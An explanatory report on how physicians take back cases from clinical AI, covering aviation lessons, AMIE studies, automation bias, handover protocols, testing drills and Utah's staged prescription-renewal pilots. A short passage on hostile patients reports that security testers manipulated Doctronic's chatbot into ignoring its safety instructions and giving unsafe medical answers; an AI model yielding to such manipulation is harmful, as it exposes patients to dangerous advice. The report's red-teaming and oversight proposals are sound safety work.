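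A clinician who takes over a case has to work out what has happened so far. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later. He could see the instruments, but he had missed the events that would have helped him interpret them. The crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

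People can also fail to notice that they need to take over. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, by Ong, Merle and colleagues, describes the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco. The pilots relied on the automatic throttle to control their speed and didn't realise they had set it up wrongly, so the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air.

Experiments support the idea that taking part in decisions helps people take over when automation fails. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found that after an automated adviser failed, people took longer to decide if it had been making the decisions alone than if they had shared in them. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly well by hand, but without the usual automation many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures.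 Their thinking skills had faded more than their manual ones, which is worrying for medicine because a physician taking back a case relies mostly on thinking.

There is some evidence of lost skill in medicine too. Ong and colleagues cite a study of endoscopists who regularly used AI to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. When they worked without AI, their detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower than before they started using it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

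Aviation is an imperfect guide to handing a case back. A pilot may have seconds to respond, while a physician with a prescription query usually has hours. But the pilot is already on board an aircraft of a standard type, and the physician may know nothing about the patient. Both need to reconstruct what happened, and a good note is an easy way to help.

Pilots also have a rule that when they no longer understand what the automation is doing, they reduce the automation step by step, or switch it off, until they regain control. A physician can safely apply this rule to prescriptions by suspending further renewals for the patient. Before she does the same with an automated infusion, she needs a safe rate to set manually.

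Ong and colleagues, who include flight-safety staff from Lufthansa, propose that clinicians regularly do some cases without AI, and that hospitals occasionally withdraw it unannounced to see how clinicians cope. Neither measure has been tested as a remedy. A renewal service could start by giving its physicians a few ordinary requests each week to decide from scratch, because physicians who see only escalated cases may forget what a normal one looks like.

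### Google's test of a physician who reviews later

Vedadi and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for Google or Google DeepMind, tested g-AMIE, a guardrailed version of Google's experimental medical chatbot AMIE, designed to consult with patients without a physician present. One program interviews the patient, and another checks each of its replies and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. After the interview, the system drafts a SOAP note and a message to the patient. A physician later edits them and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

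The test used 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times: once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 physicians who were mostly less than five years into independent practice, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, both human groups had to withhold advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians rated the results.

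| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Ranked the right diagnosis first, as marked by software | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Raters approved of the overall quality after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |

Physicians spent about 40 per cent less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full text consultation. The saving might be different if both had been measured in the same study. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the human groups' cases, probably because its notes were longer.

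The comparison with clinicians is less impressive than it looks in the table. The clinicians had no training in the unusual task of interviewing patients without sharing their opinion with them. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge how well clinicians perform in practice.

The most important result for a hand-back is that the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Independent raters thought the reviewers had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43 per cent of cases. Review by an experienced physician therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision.

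The review may still have value. The physicians corrected invented details in the notes and often added safety advice that the ratings may not have captured. They also had only two choices, though in interviews some said they wanted to ring the patient, order a test or call an ambulance. A reviewer in a real service should be able to do these things.

The delay had no medical consequences for the actors. Withholding advice while the physician is away prevents the software from giving bad advice, but it also leaves the patient without any advice. That may be acceptable for a rash, but a woman whose asthma is getting worse at 1 a.m. can't wait for a morning review. A service that copied this design would need to let the software give emergency instructions.

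### A trial in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a different version of AMIE with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to it in writing up to five days before their visit. This version did suggest possible diagnoses, for patients to discuss with their doctor. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental-health complaints.

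A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if she saw a risk of harm. None needed stopping, although supervisors spoke up in three, once to rule out a possible emergency. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90 per cent of patients and ranked it first for 56 per cent. Raters found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. The results are encouraging for supervised use, but the study can't show what would happen without supervision.

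The doctors were supposed to read the conversation or its summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27 per cent), they said they hadn't had the chance. Staff had to email the documents because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's records, and some arrived too late. The true share may differ because doctors returned surveys for only about three-fifths of visits.

In Boston, a missed summary did little harm because the doctor still saw the patient. If summaries were missed as often in a service where the morning review was the only check, more than a quarter of cases would go unchecked.

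Better evidence may come from a randomized trial with the American healthcare company Included Health. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced the trial, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* later described it as ongoing.

### When trained doctors trust a wrong answer

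A reviewer can read everything and still add little if she adopts the software's view. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (a trial by Qazi and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) tested whether training protects doctors from it.

The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the physicians sound suggestions and gave the rest suggestions with deliberate errors for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

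| Result, from the trial's preprint | Sound suggestions | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Right diagnosis named first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If physicians in the second group did as well on those three as the first group did overall, they named the right diagnosis in about 62 per cent of the flawed cases.

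But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice. Some of the physicians might have got the same cases wrong on their own. Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole drop to automation bias, which the trial's design doesn't support. The trial does show that doctors with 20 hours of training and more than 12 minutes per case, much longer than a busy physician clearing a queue would have, still didn't reliably catch the software's errors.

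### Signs that nobody is really reviewing

The Boston survey and the Qazi trial suggest two ways a reviewer may fail to check the software's work. She may never open the case, or she may open it and accept whatever the software proposes. A service needs different measurements to detect each problem.

Approval times can show that a physician didn't read a case before approving it. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word note takes about 100 seconds to read, so a physician who approves it in eight seconds hasn't read it. A long approval time is weaker evidence that she did, because she may have left the screen open while doing something else.

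In a 2026 opinion article, *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic suggest monitoring how often clinicians override the software. A low rate can mean that the reviewer is careless or that the software is good, so the service needs something to compare it with. In Utah's early results, physicians wanted more information for 9 per cent of the proposed renewals. A physician who applied the same standard to similar cases would have about a 1 in 110 chance of approving 50 in a row, so such a run deserves a closer look. A high override rate doesn't prove that the review is useful, since the g-AMIE reviewers edited often without improving the diagnoses.

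Planted errors are the best test because they can reveal both kinds of absence. Airport security has used them for years. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and notifies the screener afterwards. A renewal service could plant a request in which the proposed dose matches the bottle but not the latest prescription. The service must stop the planted request from reaching a pharmacy, whatever the reviewer decides.

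A few planted errors aren't enough to establish that a reviewing physician is reliable. One who catches ten out of ten could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, have a true detection rate as low as 74 per cent. The service should collect results over months and look at working conditions before blaming the physician for missed errors. A physician given 60 renewals to check in 20 minutes has 20 seconds for each.

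To reduce automation bias, the service can ask the reviewer for her own decision before it shows her the software's. In an experiment outside medicine, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs that made people think first reduced over-reliance on AI, although people liked them less. Asking first also takes longer, so a service might do it only for high-risk drugs and a random sample of the rest.

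### What the clinician can still undo

When the physician disagrees with something the software did overnight, her options depend on how far it has gone.

| What has happened | What she can do | Her last chance to prevent the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The software sent a renewal | Cancel it with the pharmacy | Before the patient collects it |
| The patient collected the tablets | Ring him and arrange the right ones | Before he takes one |
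| He took a wrong dose | Stop further doses if necessary and watch for harm | None for that dose |
| The software released a wrong "normal" result | Correct it and speak to him | Before he ignores a symptom or misses a test |
| The software sent a referral | Withdraw it | Before the appointment |

The clinician should review the AI's overnight work in order of how soon it will be too late to stop each action, not in order of arrival. For example, she should review a prescription renewal waiting at a pharmacy that opens at 9 a.m. before a referral for next month.

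The software can give a physician more time to review a prescription without delaying the patient's medication. If it approves a renewal at 11:40 p.m. and the pharmacy is closed until 9 a.m., it can hold the prescription until 8:45. A physician who starts at 8 a.m. then has 45 minutes to stop it with one click. If the patient needs a dose that night and a 24-hour pharmacy is open, the software should send the prescription there immediately.

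Cancelling a prescription is also a treatment decision. If a clinician cancels a renewal of apixaban because the dose is wrong, the patient may have no tablets. The screen should prompt the clinician to enter what the patient will take instead before it completes the cancellation.

### One party in charge

If the physician prescribes 2.5 mg tablets on Sunday morning and the software's referral leads the pharmacist to supply 5 mg tablets as well, the patient goes home with two bottles and may take tablets from both.

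Flight 447 had a similar problem. The pilots' control sticks weren't linked, so one pilot couldn't feel what the other was doing. The pilot on the left announced that he was taking control, and the other took it back almost immediately without saying so. Pilots normally prevent this by saying who has control and waiting for the other pilot to confirm it.

A clinical service can build the same exchange into its records:

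1. The software offers the case to the physician. Until she accepts, it remains responsible for carrying out the fallback.
2. She accepts under her own login. In the same step, the record names her as the person in charge and the software puts its planned treatment decisions on hold.
3. Her screen lists what has stopped and what is still running. A pump keeps delivering at a safe rate until she sets another.
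4. When she has finished, she closes the case or explicitly returns it. If she has to leave early, the software goes back to the escalation ladder, with no more authority than it had before.

Handover can go wrong if the clinician accepts the case just as a timer prompts the software to act. The software must check who is in charge immediately before every action, and the record must allow only one change at a time. If the software has already sent a message, the clinician's screen has to show that so she can ring the pharmacist.

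This arrangement applies only to the people and programs that use the record. A doctor at an urgent-care clinic may know nothing about it and write a third prescription. Only the patient is sure to be present at every encounter, so the service should tell him who is in charge of his case and update him whenever that changes.

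## Testing the system and releasing authority in stages

A supervised pilot can run for months without showing what the software does when a physician doesn't answer. In the first phase of Utah's Doctronic pilot, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it, so the results come from a service with a physician at work. A service that will run unattended also needs to be tested with clinicians unavailable before any patient depends on the fallback.

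### Running silently beside clinicians

In silent running, the software works on real cases but nobody acts on its output. A renewal service could do it this way:

1. The patient answers the software's questions, and a physician then decides the request without seeing what the software recommends.
2. The software records what it would have done, including whom it would have called and when, but sends nothing.
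3. A second physician compares the two decisions without knowing which came from the software.

This gives a fairer agreement rate than Utah's first phase, where the reviewing physician judges a recommendation the software has already made. The trial in Pakistan suggests that trained doctors often accept a wrong suggestion after reading it.

Silent running can also estimate how often the service would need its fallback. The team notes when the software would have called someone and checks how quickly on-call physicians answered real calls at those hours. If the software would have made 40 night calls in a month and physicians usually miss one night call in ten, about four patients a month would depend on the second person on the escalation ladder.

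Silent running works less well for a closed-loop device. An insulin pump in silent running calculates doses, but the patient receives the nurse's doses, so the next glucose reading doesn't show what the pump's dose would have done. The pump's makers also need to test it on a simulated patient whose glucose responds to its doses.

### Drills in which nobody replies

In a drill, the team enters an invented patient into the working system, blocks any real prescription and arranges for somebody to be absent. Genuine calls must still get through that night. The man with two apixaban doses on record would make a good test case, and the team could vary the absence:

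| What the team arranges | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Nobody on the escalation ladder answers | The software tries each person on time and starts the fallback while the pharmacy can still help |
| The physician accepts the case and then does nothing | The second timer expires, and the software calls her again before it tries her deputy |
| The physician accepts just as the fallback begins | Only one of them acts |
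| The roster names somebody who is on leave | The check at the start of the shift reveals the gap before any patient needs her |

Someone should play the patient and read only the messages the patient would receive. The drill fails if that person can't tell by Sunday morning that nobody has renewed the tablets, even if every timer worked.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that the system is reliable. After 20 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent at the same confidence takes about 300 drills without a failure. Engineers can run that many overnight on a copy of the system with simulated staff, and reserve drills that wake real physicians for what the copy can't test, such as whether a doctor hears her phone.

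### Cutting the network

A lost connection does the most damage halfway through an action. Suppose the software sends a prescription renewal and the connection fails before the pharmacy's confirmation arrives. When the connection returns, the software may send the renewal again, and the patient could receive two supplies. The team should cut the connection at each step in turn and check that the pharmacy ends up with either exactly one prescription or none and a warning.

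The software must also distinguish a search that finds nothing from a search that fails. Doctronic's software checks the Surescripts pharmacy network for a more recent prescription. If that check fails and a program treats the failure as "no newer prescription found", it will renew the man's old, higher dose without detecting any conflict. Engineers can test for this in minutes by disconnecting the database, entering his request and seeing whether the software stops.

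The harder test is a failure that cuts the software off from both its data and the clinician it would contact for help. If one outage blocks both the pharmacy record and the physician's phone, the software needs a message it can show the patient without using either.

### Hostile patients

Some people will try to get drugs the software should refuse. Becker's Hospital Review reports a concern that patients with substance use disorders could manipulate automated systems. Mindgard, a security firm, reported in 2026 that its testers had manipulated Doctronic's chatbot into ignoring its safety instructions and giving unsafe medical answers. Doctronic replied that the version in Utah's pilot differed from the one Mindgard had tested.

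That reply may be correct, and a fixed drug list would block some of what a manipulated chatbot might offer. But Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on a study of its general system in urgent care, which produced the 99.2 per cent figure. If the two versions differ enough for the company to discount the attack's results, the state can't assume that the study's accuracy applies to the version patients use. The remedy is to let outside testers attack that exact version, with its drug list and pharmacy connection in place, and to repeat the attack after each update.

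Testers should also play patients who change their answers without malicious intent. A man with one tablet left may report a nosebleed, see the software escalate his case, then start again and answer "no bleeding". The software should compare the two attempts and send both to the physician.

An attacker may also exploit the clinician's absence. If the software is more permissive when nobody replies, someone who knows this can request a drug at 3 a.m., or flood the physician with false requests until she stops answering. A test team should try both attacks. The fallback passes if an attacker can gain at most a few days' supply of a drug he already takes.

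### How Utah reduces physician review

Utah's pilots give the software more authority in three stages. Physicians first review its prescriptions before they go out, then review them afterwards, and finally check only a sample. The signed agreement between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set the first stage at 250 patients across all drugs. Becker's Hospital Review described the threshold in January as 250 in each medication class, but the office now lists the per-class threshold as a later change. Each medication group must reach 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must approve the move.

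TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a similar plan, with numerical pass marks, for another company, Legion Health. HealthDay gives the number of cases for Nolla Health's acne pilot, and Holland & Knight gives the pass marks.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before sending | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two physicians on each case |
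| Review after sending | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 cases | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Sampling | 5–10% a month | Ongoing samples, and audits after incidents | At least 10% a month |
| Pass marks | None in the signed agreement | Agreement above 98%, then 99% | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

A *hard stop* is a rule that bars a patient from the automatic route, such as Nolla's exclusion of pregnant women.

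Doctronic's agreement specifies what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. Physicians agreed with the software 91 per cent of the time in the first five months, which would fail Nolla's test. The company's more favourable figure of 97 per cent would still fail Legion's test.

Accounts of Doctronic's second stage also differ. The signed agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare reported in August that the company would check 10 per cent of cases. The published list of contract changes doesn't include that reduction, so the agreement is the more reliable source.

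Doctronic was still in the first stage in August 2026, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October, and the office says it must decide whether to continue. Nolla began its first stage on 5 October.

August AI's pilot follows the same pattern, with prescribers reviewing refills beforehand and, in later stages, afterwards. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the pilot's list has about 148 medicines and that the company will start with the lower-risk ones. The company needs the state's written approval before reducing human oversight. HealthDay's 4 November report still described the service as a plan.

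The groups may still be too broad. The agreement's drug list puts cetirizine and the steroid prednisone under "Inflammation/Pain", and apixaban in the same class as aspirin. If the state uses those classes, 250 renewals, mostly of aspirin, could allow the software to renew apixaban on its own.

The pilot is also small. The list has at least nine classes, so clearing them all requires at least 2,250 prescriptions. Doctronic's software completed fewer than 600 renewals from January to September. At that pace, the first stage would take nearly three years even if requests were spread evenly across the classes, and the state lets a pilot run for at most three years. Commonly prescribed classes would finish sooner. Rarely prescribed drugs should stay under full review, because merging them into larger classes would defeat the purpose of the change.

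### What 250 clean cases prove

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰.

When the error rate *p* is 1.2 per cent, the chance of a clean run is about 5 per cent. A higher error rate would make a clean run less likely, so 1.2 per cent is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives approximately the same limit.

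| Clean cases in a row | Upper limit on the rate of serious errors |
|---|---|
| 100, Nolla's first stage | 3% |
| 250, one Doctronic group | 1.2% |
| 1,250, both of Legion's review stages | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the data can't establish that. In a service that issues 50,000 renewals a year, a rate of 1.2 per cent would mean 600 serious errors a year. At Doctronic's pace, collecting 30,000 cases would take more than 37 years.

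The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only half, the upper limit for 250 cases with no serious errors found doubles to 2.4 per cent. The pilot had 13 renewals that both physicians disputed on safety grounds. If these were among 600 renewals, the upper limit on the rate of such disagreements is about 3.4 per cent.

The number of clean cases required depends on the drug. With the invented escalation thresholds used earlier, apixaban needs about 1,500, a blood-pressure drug 150 and cetirizine 15. A uniform requirement of 250 cases is far more than cetirizine needs and far too few for apixaban.

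Pass marks based on agreement have a similar weakness in small samples. If Nolla's software agrees with the physicians in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10 per cent. The rule about hard stops is stricter, but how well it can be tested depends on how many patients trigger one. If only five of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the software stops all five, it could still miss up to 45 per cent of pregnant patients. Nolla should add invented patients who ought to be stopped to the test, because waiting for enough real ones would take years.

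An agreement rate also counts trivial and dangerous differences the same way. The American College of Physicians argued in a letter to the chair of the Utah Medical Licensing Board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. A service should publish serious errors separately and give the number of cases each figure is based on.

### What a monthly sample misses

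Once a pilot reaches the sampling stage, physicians no longer see most cases. Suppose the software makes two serious errors in a month, and a physician checks a random 10 per cent of its renewals. Each error has a 90 per cent chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that she sees at least one is

1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19 per cent.

Suppose two renewals a month contain errors. If a reviewer checks 5 per cent of renewals, the minimum in Doctronic's agreement, she has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one error in the first month. If she checks 10 per cent, there is still a 53 per cent chance that after three months she has seen none of the six errors. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one in the first month, she would have to check 78 per cent of the renewals.

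Sampling suits large services looking for common faults. If 5 per cent of 10,000 monthly renewals were wrong, a 10 per cent sample would contain about 50 errors. At the Utah pilot's pace of fewer than 70 renewals a month, a 10 per cent sample would contain only about seven cases. Reviewing every renewal, at five minutes each, would take a physician less than six hours a month, so workload is little reason to stop full review.

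Targeted review helps more than a slightly larger random sample. Doctronic's agreement provides for a language model to check every patient conversation. Suppose there were two serious errors and the model flagged half of all such errors. If a physician read every flagged conversation plus a random tenth of the rest, her chance of seeing at least one of the two errors would be about 80 per cent, compared with 19 per cent from a random tenth alone. The random sample is still necessary because a second model tends to miss the same errors as the first.

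### What the reviews can justify

A series of reviewed cases without errors can justify letting the software issue prescriptions for the same drug, to the same kind of patient, with a physician checking them afterwards. The check must come before an error does lasting harm. A weekly review is soon enough for Nolla's acne creams, since a few days of redness will pass, but not for apixaban. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says clinicians will review renewals "soon after" issue in the second stage, but the signed agreement sets no deadline.

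The reviews can't justify leaving the software unsupervised at night, because Utah's stages don't measure what happens to unanswered calls. Doctronic must report how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, but the agreement doesn't require it to report how long they wait for one. In the last stage, the company must also measure the time from a request to its transmission to the pharmacy. The average would leave out requests that are never transmitted, so it wouldn't show whether patients had been forgotten.

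The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has also put off most measures of benefit until later stages, after the software has been shown to be safe. This leaves the first stage with little evidence about the patients who went without their medicines, although testing safety first is reasonable for a new drug.

A service could cover the gap by extending the hours in stages as well as reducing review:

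1. The software runs silently for long enough to include nights, weekends and a public holiday.
2. Physicians approve each prescription before it goes out, while the team runs drills with invented patients.
3. The software acts alone on low-risk drugs during staffed hours, and a physician reviews each case the same day.
4. It does the same at night, once the drills have succeeded and someone has reviewed the daytime cases.
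5. Physicians move to sampling, one drug at a time.

With this order, the software makes its first independent mistakes when someone is there to correct them. The order is slower than Utah's plan, and patients who need help at night wait longest for it. A service can help those patients in the meantime by paying for a night physician during the first three steps, which would also show how many calls come in at night.

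### The Medical Licensing Board's demand to suspend the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot before the software had renewed any prescriptions on its own. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately pending further discussion. They argued that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years, and complained that financial motives had overridden the need for medical review.

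The state refused the next day. Its main reason was that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was already "operating safely at the standard of care". It denied any financial interest in the outcome and pointed out that the board's role was advisory. It also objected that the board should have agreed on the letter in a public meeting. But it invited board members to examine the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists to review them.

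Doctronic said it was following the process as designed and promised that physicians would stay involved throughout, according to a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

The state had a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because no patient was yet receiving an unreviewed renewal. Its response to the board's worry about what would follow was weaker. It said it could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks, but the signed agreement sets no numerical thresholds for them. A demand for published pass marks before the second stage would have been harder to refuse. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the board still wanted the pilot halted.

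Several things changed after the letter:

- The state and the board set up a joint working group, which now sees proposals before approval.
- The count of 250 applies to each medication group, and two drugs are off Doctronic's list.
- The state began an independent review of Doctronic's data, and outside evaluators will examine new proposals.
- Nolla met the board before its pilot won approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews.

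The last change gives the board some influence over a running pilot, which an advisory letter could not do. In July, the Inquirer had described the refill programme's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them doctors. But the state's list of changes to Doctronic's contract still doesn't include a pass mark.

### When to take authority back

A service should write down its grounds for withdrawing authority before it releases any, because afterwards it will have patients and revenue to lose. In Utah, withdrawal is largely up to the state. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. If Doctronic doesn't meet its obligations, the office can ask for fuller reports and a plan, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. That could take weeks, whereas the state's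 newer care pilots return to full physician review immediately after a severe incident.

These rules would suit a renewal service:

| What happens | What the service does at once | What restores the authority |
|---|---|---|
| The software does something its mandate forbids | Stops all unsupervised action | Engineers find the cause and repeat the tests |
| A patient comes to serious harm after a renewal | Has physicians approve every renewal of that drug | An investigation clears the software, or engineers correct it |
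| The fallback fails or starts too late | Stops unsupervised action in hours without cover | A new series of drills succeeds |
| The escalation rate leaves its normal range | Has physicians review that group of drugs | Somebody explains the change |
| The model, its instructions or a data source changes | Returns to review before sending | The new version passes on old and new cases |
| Reviews fall behind | Limits renewals to the number physicians can check | They clear the backlog |

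One forbidden action is enough to stop the whole system, because a fixed rule should never fail. A single stroke is weaker evidence of a fault, since some patients on the correct dose of apixaban also have strokes, but it still justifies extra review while someone investigates.

A fall in the escalation rate may mean that the software has started to miss warning signs, and a rise can overwhelm the physician on call. Suppose a service receives 250 requests a month and normally escalates 28 per cent, or 70. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, the count will be between about 49 and 91 in nearly every month, so anything outside that range needs an explanation. A slow fall to 24 per cent, or 60 a month, would stay inside the range, and the service would need to combine about six months of counts to detect it. The service should also count each group of drugs separately, because extra escalations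 for cetirizine can hide missing escalations for apixaban.

The Utah plan is particularly weak on software updates. Under its agreement, Doctronic is expected to keep using clinical results to improve its software, but the count of reviewed cases doesn't restart when the software changes. A company can check an update with little physician time by running the old and new versions on, say, 1,000 stored requests. If the versions disagree on 40, physicians need to read only those. But the stored requests contain answers to the old version's questions, so a new version that no longer asks about bleeding could still pass. The company therefore also needs to put new cases through full review.

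A service can return to full physician review only if enough physicians are available. At five minutes a case, a service with 3,000 renewals a month needs about 25 physician hours a month to review a 10 per cent sample and 250 to review every case. It would have to arrange the extra hours within a day. KPCW reports that Intermountain Health, one of Utah's large health systems, expects up to 40 per cent of today's providers to have retired by 2035, so finding physicians may get harder. The service should limit its volume to what its reserve physicians could review. With 100 reserve hours a month, the limit would be 1,200 renewals a month.

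If the service withdraws the software's authority at 2 a.m. and no physician is available, the patients already in the queue need the same fallback as anyone whose call goes unanswered.
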